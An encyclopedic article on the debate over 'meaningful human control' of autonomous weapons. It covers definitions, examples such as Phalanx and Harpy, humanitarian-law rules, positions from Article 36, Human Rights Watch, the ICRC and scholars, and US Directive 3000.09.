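# Meaningful human control over weapons: what it requires and whether it can improve human ethical decisions

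## Autonomous weapons and the question of human control

Meaningful human control is a disputed standard for how people must govern the use of force by autonomous weapon systems, which find and strike targets without human intervention once switched on. Diplomats, soldiers, campaigners and philosophers have argued over the phrase since it appeared in 2013, often in Geneva, where states discuss these weapons under the treaty known as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Almost everyone involved wants some human control, but they disagree about what it consists of. Some want a person to decide on every attack. Others would accept a trained operator who can stop the weapon, or moral reasons and limits that people build into it beforehand. A more ambitious demand is that the system should help its users make better decisions than they would without it.

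### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines the term in nearly the same words in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The definition covers only autonomy in the two critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. It excludes a missile that locks on to a ship an officer has already picked out, however sophisticated its guidance, and a drone that flies itself but doesn't select or engage targets. An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC treats the landmine as a rudimentary example.

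A mine and an advanced drone work in much the same way. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the reading matches a stored description called the target profile. The person who activated the weapon has decided what kind of thing it will attack, but usually does not know which particular one it will strike, or exactly where and when.

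The word "select" can mislead here because armed forces select targets in stages, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. NATO planners begin with the sets of targets that their governments permit, then narrow the list through intelligence work, legal review and ranking. Finally, a crew confirms that the object in front of it is the one on the list. An autonomous weapon takes over a late part of that process, matching an object to a profile that people chose. Even a fully autonomous strike therefore involves human decisions, and much of the argument about control is over whether those earlier decisions are enough.

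The standard old example is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for shooting down missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. It was first installed on the USS Coral Sea in 1980. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx detects, evaluates and tracks the threat, fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all automatically. More than twenty other states have adopted it, with little protest. It defends a ship and fires mostly at plainly military targets, and civilians are seldom nearby.

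Loitering munitions are newer and harder to classify. These are unmanned aircraft with an explosive warhead that can stay over an area for a long time before striking. Many carry cameras through which a soldier chooses the target, so they are not autonomous in the sense used here. Others, such as Israel's Harpy, are. The Harpy, which the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) dates to the early 1990s, searches for radar installations and attacks them without anyone approving the specific target. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether some recent models are autonomous. A post on the ICRC's blog (2023) noted that most manufacturers say an operator controls the release of force, but some also hint that their products could attack without one. It gave the Kargu-2 as an example.

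*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collected twelve official definitions and found that they differed widely. The British definition, from 2018, required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that Phalanx and Harpy fall far short of. France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems that did not yet exist. A government that uses such a definition can renounce autonomous weapons without giving up any weapons it already has.

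Decision-support systems, unlike autonomous weapons, propose or rank options, including targets, and leave the decision to a person. The American programme Maven, for instance, runs image-recognition software on video and satellite images and marks objects for human analysts. The legal difference is fairly clear, because an autonomous weapon applies force itself, whereas a person must make at least one decision before a decision-support system's output leads to the use of force. But Sari accepts that while some of these tools leave the operator a real choice, others may reduce the operator's role to confirmation.

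### In, on and off the loop

Military writers often sort weapons by a person's role in finding, choosing and striking a target. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until somebody approves the strike. With a person on the loop, it can fire by itself, but somebody watches and can override it. With the person off the loop, nobody can approve or override a strike after launch.

The ICRC counts guns like Phalanx among the systems whose users can cancel or suspend an attack, so Phalanx normally has a person on the loop. But the Navy built such guns for what *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) calls "automated responses that exceed human reaction times", against threats that may be seconds from impact. A sailor can switch the gun off, but it is much less certain that they could notice a wrong target and stop the burst in time. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous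 future of warfare* repeats the defence analyst Paul Scharre's account of munitions like Harpy, which search for targets and strike what they find, with no human able to intervene. On that account, Harpy counts as off the loop. Scharre contrasts it with a homing missile, which a person aims and which has only a short flight in which to find its target.

These labels describe how people supervise a weapon more than the weapon itself. In January 2026 a small BAE Systems drone over a Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive charge on it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stressed that the drone had relied on a map drawn by people. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) recounted that a backup pilot kept a continuous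 link to the aircraft but never used it, so the test had a person on the loop. However, the drone detected and ranked the objects on board, without needing the link. If an enemy had jammed the radio, the pilot would have been off the loop with the same aircraft and software.

### The rules an attacker must follow

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs every attack made with an autonomous weapon, though it does not mention such weapons by name. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the three rules that matter most.

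- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Fighters who are surrendering, or whom wounds or sickness have put out of action, are protected as well.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the incidental harm they should expect to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
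- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide on an attack must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules.

All of this takes judgment about a particular place at a particular moment. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one who is about to shoulder it. A civilian lorry that carries troops to the front is a lawful target only while the army is using it. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon cannot make such judgments about the actual target, because they do not yet know what it will be. The ICRC argues that they must instead judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and that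 this can work only under tight limits on both.

Sari, by contrast, argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular person or object the weapon engages, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. Either a person must remain able to check the target later, or the machine must do part of the verification, but the ICRC holds that people cannot delegate legal determinations to a machine.

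Autonomous weapons can also create a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which no person can fairly bear responsibility. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance. The commander used an approved weapon in the approved way and could not have foreseen the error. The programmers never intended it and had tested for everything they could think of. Punishing the weapon makes no sense. In Just Security's *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons*, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called this an "accountability gap" and put it first among three worries they found behind the demand for human control.

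Adding a person does not automatically close the gap, because people misuse machine advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following wrong advice when one could have known better, and algorithm aversion means rejecting correct advice. If software labels a lorry as a rocket launcher while the video plainly shows a load of drainpipes, an operator who approves the strike shows automation bias. If the software correctly labels the lorry as civilian, an operator who distrusts the label and fires shows algorithm aversion. Training that makes operators more suspicious of the machine could reduce the first error and increase the second.

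### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry had been less firm in a 2011 doctrine note. It described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal", provided the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles.

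Article 36, a small British group that works on the control of weapons, took up this mismatch. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review new weapons for legality. In *Killer Robots* (2013), published on the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London, it observed that a promise of human control alone rules out almost no weapons, because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. The group therefore asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and gave a first sketch of what that would require of an operator. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* credits Richard Moyes, who directs Article 36, with coining the term.

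Moyes set out the reasoning most plainly in a 2016 background paper from Article 36. It starts from two premises: people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and a person who presses a fire button because a computer signals it, without understanding what is going on, is not in control in any substantive sense. So there must be human control, and it must pass some threshold. The word "meaningful" refers to that threshold without defining it. Moyes conceded that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would have worked as well and been just as vague until states agreed on what the term required. He deliberately left that open for negotiation.

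The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported. When states held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, many welcomed the concept, though others thought it needed more work. By 2016 campaigners were using it to define the weapons they opposed. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

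In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted that the phrase "meaningful human control" was appealing partly because people with no technical training could understand it and partly because it spared diplomats from having to predict where robotics was heading. UNIDIR did not think the lack of a definition made the phrase unusable. The law of war already relies on terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that its treaties leave undefined.

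They also saw that the vague wording hid a disagreement. Some took control to mean that an operator watches the weapon and makes every critical decision, including whether to attack a given target. Others thought that good design and reliable, predictable functioning could provide control with nobody in the loop, so the two camps could endorse the same sentence and still disagree about Harpy. Many people who used the phrase also dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether the control was meant to be over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

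The Center for a New American Security researchers were harsher, and warned of a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They observed that a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers, yet is in control. In their view, any definition that ruled out large classes of weapons already in uncontroversial use would miss what is new about autonomy. The United States has resisted the phrase, which Project Ploughshares attributes partly to fear that it would bring existing American systems under scrutiny. States in Geneva have since moved to other wording. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that by August 2026 their draft referred to "human judgement and control".

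### Control for what purpose

In 2023 the philosopher Jovana Davidovic offered an explanation of why the definitions never converge. People argue about who should exercise control, and at what point, without first saying what they want it for. Control can solve several unrelated problems, she argued, and each calls for a different arrangement of people and machines. She named five purposes:

1. Safety and precision. The person is there to prevent mistakes and avoid harm.
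2. Responsibility and accountability. Somebody must answer for the outcome, or at least be able to explain why the decision went one way and not the other.
3. Morality and dignity. Machines lack moral reasoning, or it is an affront to human dignity to be killed by one.
4. Democratic engagement and consent. Those whom a decision affects should understand it well enough to accept or contest it.
5. Institutional stability. Visible human control gives the public a reason to trust an institution, sometimes even when it changes nothing else.

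Safety is the clearest example of how the purpose of human control determines the human's role. Davidovic reasoned that if the only aim is fewer mistakes, the human should go wherever works best, which is a purely empirical question. With Phalanx, requiring a sailor to approve each burst could mean losing the ship, because the missile would arrive first. The sailor would instead supervise the gun, and the useful human decisions would come earlier: whether to switch it on, in which waters, and against what kinds of object. With a slower weapon, in a street where soldiers and civilians mix, tests might well show that it works best to have a person in the loop checking every target.

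Davidovic's list of purposes was meant for automated decisions in general, and the last two suit war poorly. She illustrated the fourth with parole hearings, where a prisoner might challenge a risk score, but enemy soldiers have no such hearing. The fifth is more troubling because the mere appearance of control can satisfy it, and Moyes added the word "meaningful" to exclude that. This leaves three purposes that could justify requiring human control over weapons. Davidovic accepted that a single demand for control may rest on more than one of them, but she gave no rule for what to do when they conflict.

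The safety and dignity arguments for human control do conflict. On most accounts of dignity, she noted, a person must make the final decision before someone is killed, however accurate the weapon is. Phalanx hardly tests this idea because it usually targets missiles, but Harpy does because it targets radars, which have crews. If Harpy rarely struck the wrong thing, that could in principle satisfy someone who wants human control for the sake of safety. It would not satisfy someone concerned with dignity, who would still ask whether any person decided that this crew should die.

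## A human decision on each attack

The strictest view of meaningful human control is that a person must decide on each attack. That person must consider the particular target, its surroundings and the likely harm before the weapon strikes, and neither a campaign plan nor a programmer's settings can replace that decision. Campaigners put the view forward in 2013, and lawyers and philosophers have since refined it. They have never fully agreed on how much a weapon may do between one human decision and the next, which is the view's hardest problem.

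### What Article 36 asked for

When Article 36 urged Britain to commit to control over individual attacks, it named three minimum requirements:

- Information. The operator and the planners need to know what is in the target area, why a given object has come up as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and in the longer term.
- Action. A person must take a positive step to start the attack.
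- Accountability. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The first requirement does most of the work, because someone who merely presses a button on a computer's signal could meet the other two.

Article 36 based its case for a human decision on the law. The British defence ministry had written that distinction and proportionality would be difficult for a machine to "solve". Article 36 replied that these rules have no solution of that kind. No formula sets how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, and lawyers and governments disagree about what to count on each side and how to treat doubt. The law leaves the balance to a commander's moral judgment, and it keeps its force because people who could break it choose to comply. A machine makes no such choice, and hardly anyone would want to field one that could. If this is right,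 better software would not remove the need for a human decision. But the argument is much stronger for a strike in a town than for one on a missile over open sea, where a commander has little civilian harm to weigh.

The group accepted that one attack may include several target objects, and it did not ask for a person to approve every hit. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats in Geneva, worked through such a case. A sensor-fused shell, such as the German SMArt 155, flies to an area a commander has picked. Its sensors then search for a programmed signature, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. The commander cannot choose which object it strikes, and a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. Still, if the area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander can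 be expected to know what else is there and to judge the attack as a whole.

On this account, humans lose control when a weapon carries out "multiple attacks that require specific timely consideration" of the target, the context and the effects. Article 36 asked states that own existing sensor-fused shells to explain how they keep control over them, but did not say whether the shells meet this standard. It worried that without a firm limit, each improvement in sensors would become a reason to let weapons search wider areas for longer.

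### The four elements of Roff and Moyes

Heather Roff, then a research fellow at Oxford, and Moyes expanded this sketch in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They began with human control over technology in general and concluded that it has four elements.

The first is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. A weapon should do what its designers intended and limit the harm when it fails, and its operator should be able to find out what it is doing and why. The second is accurate information for the user about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and where they will use it. Predictability depends partly on this information, since even a well-tested weapon can surprise a user who does not know the surroundings.

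The third element is timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention. A person has to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still good. Where a system works faster than people can, Roff and Moyes allowed the intervention to stop it to come from "another system, process, or human", and they said that "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off could therefore meet the requirement for intervention, although people often take this view to require a person to control the weapon directly.

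The last element is accountability to a certain standard. It works partly in advance, because people take more care when they expect to face consequences. It also applies to the organisations that build and field the weapon. A commander's liability for failing to prevent a subordinate's crime already depends on whether the commander had "effective control". Roff has suggested that, for the near term, advanced autonomous weapons be treated like the marine mammals that armed forces use to locate mines and detect divers. A handler who failed to train the animal properly would be guilty of dereliction of duty.

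None of the four elements mentions individual attacks. Roff and Moyes took that focus from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They inferred that the drafters expected people to use their own judgment on each attack. On this reading, control must exist at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to apply the law. A general who approves a campaign does not thereby control the attacks within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. The treaty's wording does not strictly require this conclusion. It also covers those who plan attacks, and a planner might claim to have taken precautions for several strikes at once.

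Roff and Moyes admitted that nobody has defined an attack in practical terms. An attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and how close together these must be in space or time is partly an open question.

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) later turned the four elements into questions for the officials who review new weapons. What else, including people, might fit the target profile? How long can the weapon operate, and how many times can it strike? What can it report back, and can the commander then switch it off or change its settings? The answers affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller area and a shorter search. The group also said it was not asking for absolute control, since users of ordinary weapons do not know exactly what will happen either.

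### Human Rights Watch and the case for prohibition

In its 2016 memorandum, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch argued that people should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee this. It meant control over a weapon's critical functions, with a commander or operator choosing when the weapon fires on a target.

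Human Rights Watch's case was partly legal. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering, can depend on tone of voice or body language, which people can read because they identify with other people. Proportionality requires a new judgment in each case, traditionally by the standard of a reasonable commander. The group also made a moral case, based partly on dignity and partly on empathy, which it thought could restrain killing only if people control whom to target and when to fire. The empathy argument is the weaker one, because soldiers also bring fear and anger to those decisions.

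Its argument about accountability was more precise. A commander who lacked control over a weapon would escape direct liability because the weapon acted independently. The commander would usually escape liability as a superior too, because that requires an ability to prevent or punish the crime. If the law required control, a court could convict a commander for using a weapon without it, even if the weapon did nothing unlawful. The prosecution would not have to link a particular death to someone's intention.

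Governments supported the principle of human control more readily than a ban. Human Rights Watch counted at least nine states that referred to human control at the 2014 meeting in Geneva and at least 27 in 2015, but by November 2015 only nine had called for a pre-emptive ban. Human Rights Watch's own position has since become less absolute. It now campaigns for a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons, and acknowledges that some have existed for years within limits on their targets, duration, area and surroundings. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the Geneva draft, which combines prohibitions with regulations, as it stood or in a stronger form.

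Much of the 2016 argument was about human targets and does not apply when the target is a missile, which has no body language and cannot surrender. Rules could therefore be strict for weapons that target people and more lenient for others, which is roughly the Red Cross's position.

### The Red Cross position in 2026

The ICRC set out its current position in its August 2026 working paper for the Geneva expert group. It asked states to keep both the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control, with all its practical detail, and its ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also wanted to keep the rules on testing and reliability, which it considered essential to making human control meaningful. But it thought the draft had two serious gaps.

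The first was the lack of any ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed to prohibit, in all circumstances, weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with those whose target profile represents people in some other way. It found it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that armed groups, criminals or terrorists would acquire these weapons, and that police forces would too, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

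The second gap concerned which objects autonomous weapons may target. The ICRC wanted to limit these to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects, such as a civilian bus carrying troops, become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and may no longer be lawful targets when the weapon arrives. Earlier drafts, including one from December 2025, had contained this restriction, but it had since been removed.

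The ICRC's position on human targets is as strict as anything Human Rights Watch asked for. It would bar autonomous weapons from selecting people as targets, so a human would have to make that choice. Its position on objects is looser, and ICRC (2026) material for governments states that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". Military radars are on the list of acceptable targets, so a Harpy could in principle be allowed if its user could anticipate and limit its effects.

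An attack on the radar would still kill its crew, and an attack on a tank would kill the crew inside. Treating people and objects differently makes sense if the purpose is to avoid mistakes, because a tank will still be a tank an hour later, whereas a soldier may have surrendered. It is harder to reconcile with the ICRC's moral arguments. In a joint appeal with the UN Secretary-General, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), its president called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line". The proposed ban, however, would protect a soldier on foot but not one inside a tank.

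### Three functions for the human controller

Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, kept the reasons behind the strict view but gave up the idea of one rule for every weapon. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they argued that a human controller has three functions, which they called fail-safe actor, accountability attractor and moral agency enactor.

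As a fail-safe actor, a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or causing excessive harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini allowed that autonomous weapons might one day match or beat soldiers on average, but machines would still make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers who deliberately probed image-recognition systems got them to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would spot at once. The law requires all feasible precautions, so an army that removes the person who could catch such errors has arguably failed to take one. This argument depends on people actually catching the errors at the speed and workload of combat, which needs to be tested by experiment.

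An accountability attractor ensures that a court can hold somebody criminally responsible. For this role, Amoroso and Tamburrini used the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if the commander gave a particular order and would not occur without that order. The commander can rely on this link between order and outcome only while the battlefield resembles the one they had in mind.

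That can fail with a newer version of the Harpy, the Harpy NG, which can search for up to nine hours. Suppose a commander launches one against a mobile radar in empty country, and the enemy then drives the radar to a spot beside a school. If the Harpy strikes there, the commander can plead that they could not have known. This leaves a responsibility gap. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court might convict nobody for an act that would have been a crime if a soldier had chosen to do it. State compensation would not fill the gap, in the authors' view, because it repairs the damage without condemning anyone.

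The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a conscientious commander would use such a weapon only where they knew that the conditions for a permissible attack held, and that one who used it elsewhere would be to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini answered that commanders often cannot make that assessment in a fast-changing battle. Burri could fairly say that launching the weapon without that assessment is itself the offence. But the offence would be recklessness, and Roff and Moyes pointed out that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities.

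A moral agency enactor ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This function comes from the dignity argument, and it requires each such decision to be traceable to a human intention.

Amoroso and Tamburrini insisted that human control must perform all three functions, always. They then rejected three simple policies:

- The Dutch government's "wider loop" counts control as sufficient if commanders exercise it when they plan the attack. That can work for a fixed target that they have already located. It does not work for targets that turn up during a mission, and it leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch.
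- A rule against all autonomy would prohibit defences such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which have raised no serious legal or ethical dispute when crews use them against incoming shells and missiles.
- Putting a person on the loop of every weapon would not stop armies from building faster ones, until the supervisor could only watch. People are also more prone to automation bias when their sole power is to override what a machine has already decided.

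### Rules that vary with the weapon and its use

Their alternative sorts weapons by five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and assigns a level to each use. Levels 1 and 2 are the default. Any use with less human control needs an internationally agreed exception.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | Where the model allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
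| 1 | Strikes what the person chose | Selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | Everywhere |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack | By agreed exception: targets that people chose during planning, or human and crewed targets in places without civilians |
| 4 | Selects and engages | Supervises and can override | By agreed exception: purely defensive weapons that fire only at objects |
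| 5 | Selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | Nothing further | Only if limits on time and space are so tight that the choice remains traceable to a person |

The exceptions are "bridge rules", if-then statements that connect the three functions to a particular weapon. The "if" part covers the weapon's purpose, its setting and how it works. Purpose includes whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether planners chose the target in advance, and whether the target contains people. Setting is mostly about how orderly the surroundings are and whether civilians may be present. How the weapon works includes features that make it harder to predict, such as loitering, learned behaviour and swarming, which push the required level back up towards 1 or 2. The "then" part states the required level. For example, one rule says roughly that if a weapon only defends against objects and operates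 in a sufficiently orderly setting, a person must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it.

The exceptions follow from the functions. When planners have already chosen a target, the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed to make the attack unlawful, so approval at level 3 is enough. On the high seas or in a desert without civilians, a weapon may select human targets, but somebody must still approve each attack, because a soldier there can be wounded or try to surrender just as in a city. Level 4 would not reliably protect such soldiers, so under the model it applies only to weapons that fire at objects.

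Two hard cases show how Amoroso and Tamburrini decided what counts as level 5. In the first, an operator fires a salvo of missiles at a particular column of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. They placed this case at level 1 because the operator had already picked out that column and meant to destroy all of it, although it resembles level 5 in that each missile selects its own target.

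The second case is Brimstone, a British missile that can search a "kill box" drawn by its operator and attack targets it finds there. The operator must believe the box contains valid targets, since the missile would otherwise be wasted, but has not identified any of them. The authors saw a missing link between the operator and the target, and although they called the case borderline, they would not make an exception for it. They added that an earlier version worked only in this autonomous mode, which the Royal Air Force found incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the air force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let a person select the target by laser.

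A formal power to approve or veto is not enough either. Operators would need to understand what the machine has processed and why it proposes a target, and their training would have to cover its likely failures. The authors wanted a treaty to include these duties and to require any state seeking an exception to notify the others and give its legal and ethical reasons. They thought this stricter than the proposals the ICRC had made by then, mainly because a person would have to choose a weapon's targets until states agreed otherwise, whereas the ICRC's approach would make any weapon outside the listed prohibitions lawful, subject to constraints.

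### Is it a ban in disguise?

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, objects that requiring human control over each attack amounts to a "ban in disguise" on autonomous weapons. If control requires a person to take part in each attack, and every permissible weapon must be under control, then no autonomous weapon is permissible.

Wood thinks this requirement would also outlaw many systems that few people want to outlaw. Anti-missile guns often operate with nobody in or on the loop, as do the active protection systems that shield vehicles from incoming fire. Defensive cyber tools must act without waiting for a human. Even some weapons with no autonomy could fail the requirement, such as one that scatters several warheads over an area. If each warhead's strike is an attack, the person who fired the weapon cannot foresee the exact conditions of any of them. Wood adds that this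 reading is wrong in law, where "attack" can refer to a larger concerted effort and need not mean each single strike.

The charge of disguise is unfair to the campaigners. Article 36's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) stated openly that a duty of control would prohibit systems that operate without it, and Wood acknowledges that these groups have called for bans. Years before Wood wrote, Article 36 and Roff and Moyes had also accepted that one attack can include several targets, rather than treating every warhead as a separate attack.

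His point about defensive weapons is harder to answer. Suppose a crew switches on its Phalanx in a dangerous strait, and the gun fires at one missile at noon and another at three. If both firings are part of one attack, the crew made its decision when it switched the gun on. If they are two attacks, the gun went from one to the next without an order, which Roff and Moyes forbid. A definition of "attack" broad enough to permit this use of Phalanx would also let the user of a Harpy NG call nine hours of searching a single attack.

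Roff and Moyes saw the danger of stretching the word "attack" and wanted the requirement of human control to prevent it. The broader the attack, they argued, the less a commander knows about each part of it, until nobody can meaningfully predict the result. That suggests a workable test, in which an attack may be no larger than the commander's knowledge can cover. The Phalanx crew would probably pass, because they know roughly what is likely to come at them fast across open water, but the Harpy's user often would not, because they don't know what will be standing next to the radar. However, somebody could foresee a weapon's effects well enough to pass without deciding on any particular target, so defending the strict view in this way makes it less strict.

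Article 36 has moved partly in this direction. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group told delegates that "meaningful human control" is an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific rules about the context of use and the user's understanding of the weapon. The ICRC's proposals also avoid most of Wood's objection, because the ICRC lists missiles as acceptable targets.

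Amoroso and Tamburrini answered this objection with the exception at level 4. They agreed that a uniform ban on autonomy would prohibit some weapons that should be allowed, and they offered negotiated exceptions partly to win over governments that feared losing their Phalanx and Iron Dome systems. But states would have to agree on each exception by consensus. Until they did, the default would apply, and a defensive gun that chose its own targets would be in breach. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubted that states would take up a treaty on human control quickly, because major military powers, including the United States, were resisting it.

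The exception may also be too narrow to cover Phalanx, the weapon it was meant to allow. It covers defences that fire only at objects, but Phalanx can also shoot down aircraft, which may have a pilot. The model seems to require approval before the gun fires at a crewed aircraft, even at sea. A navy could set the gun to engage only missiles, or have a sailor approve any other target, and it might consider either restriction reasonable.

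Speed is the remaining difficulty. Level 4 depends on a supervisor who can override the weapon, but Phalanx is so fast that the supervisor could stop a run of wrong shots but would not be deciding on each engagement. Human control would then depend on the decisions people make before they switch the gun on, and Wood would rely on such decisions for autonomous weapons in general.

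## Appropriate judgment and operator oversight

American policy relies heavily on the decisions people make before a weapon fires, and it describes its goal as judgment instead of control. The Pentagon first issued the rule, an internal order called Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed forces to design weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting in which a weapon is used.

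People often confuse appropriate judgment with operator oversight, which is a separate demand that a trained person supervise the weapon and be able to approve, stop or override it. The directive treats weapons with this supervision more leniently but does not require it for every weapon.

### What the directive requires

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator can override it. An operator who fires a salvo at one column of tanks is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while a Brimstone that searches a set area for any tanks it can find is autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini drew the same distinction, but they would forbid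 the autonomous use, whereas the Pentagon would send it to senior officials for review.

Once targets start to move, it is harder to tell whether the operator or the weapon is selecting them. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one, or whether that would mean the swarm was selecting its own targets.

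Both kinds of weapon must meet the same general requirements:

- Design. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.
- Testing. Trials must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Engineers must test again after software changes, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests.
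- Interfaces. A trained operator must readily understand which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. The display must show the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Training. The armed services must certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate judgment. The training must also cover the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including what an enemy might do to exploit them.

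Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice. If the US Army wanted a weapon like the Harpy, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to verify before formal development began that the design allowed for human judgment in planning and use. They would also check that the design accounted for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that there were plans for testing, and that lawyers had completed a preliminary review.

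Before the army could field the weapon, a second panel would have to approve it. The first panel had reviewed plans, but the second would need evidence that the training and interfaces worked and that engineers could quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaved in unintended ways. The army would need both approvals again if it later gave the weapon substantially different software or a new set of targets.

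Phalanx would not need this review, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel (equipment) as targets. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. This is close to the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini made for defensive weapons, but theirs would need other states' agreement, while this one needs only a Pentagon decision.

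### What it does not require

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written shortly before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in American defence policy.

The directive also does not require an operator to supervise every weapon after launch. It adopts a principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour, but it treats operator-supervised weapons as only one type of autonomous weapon. The senior panels could therefore in principle approve a Harpy that nobody was watching, but only if they found that people had exercised enough judgment earlier, when deciding where to send it, for how long and against what.

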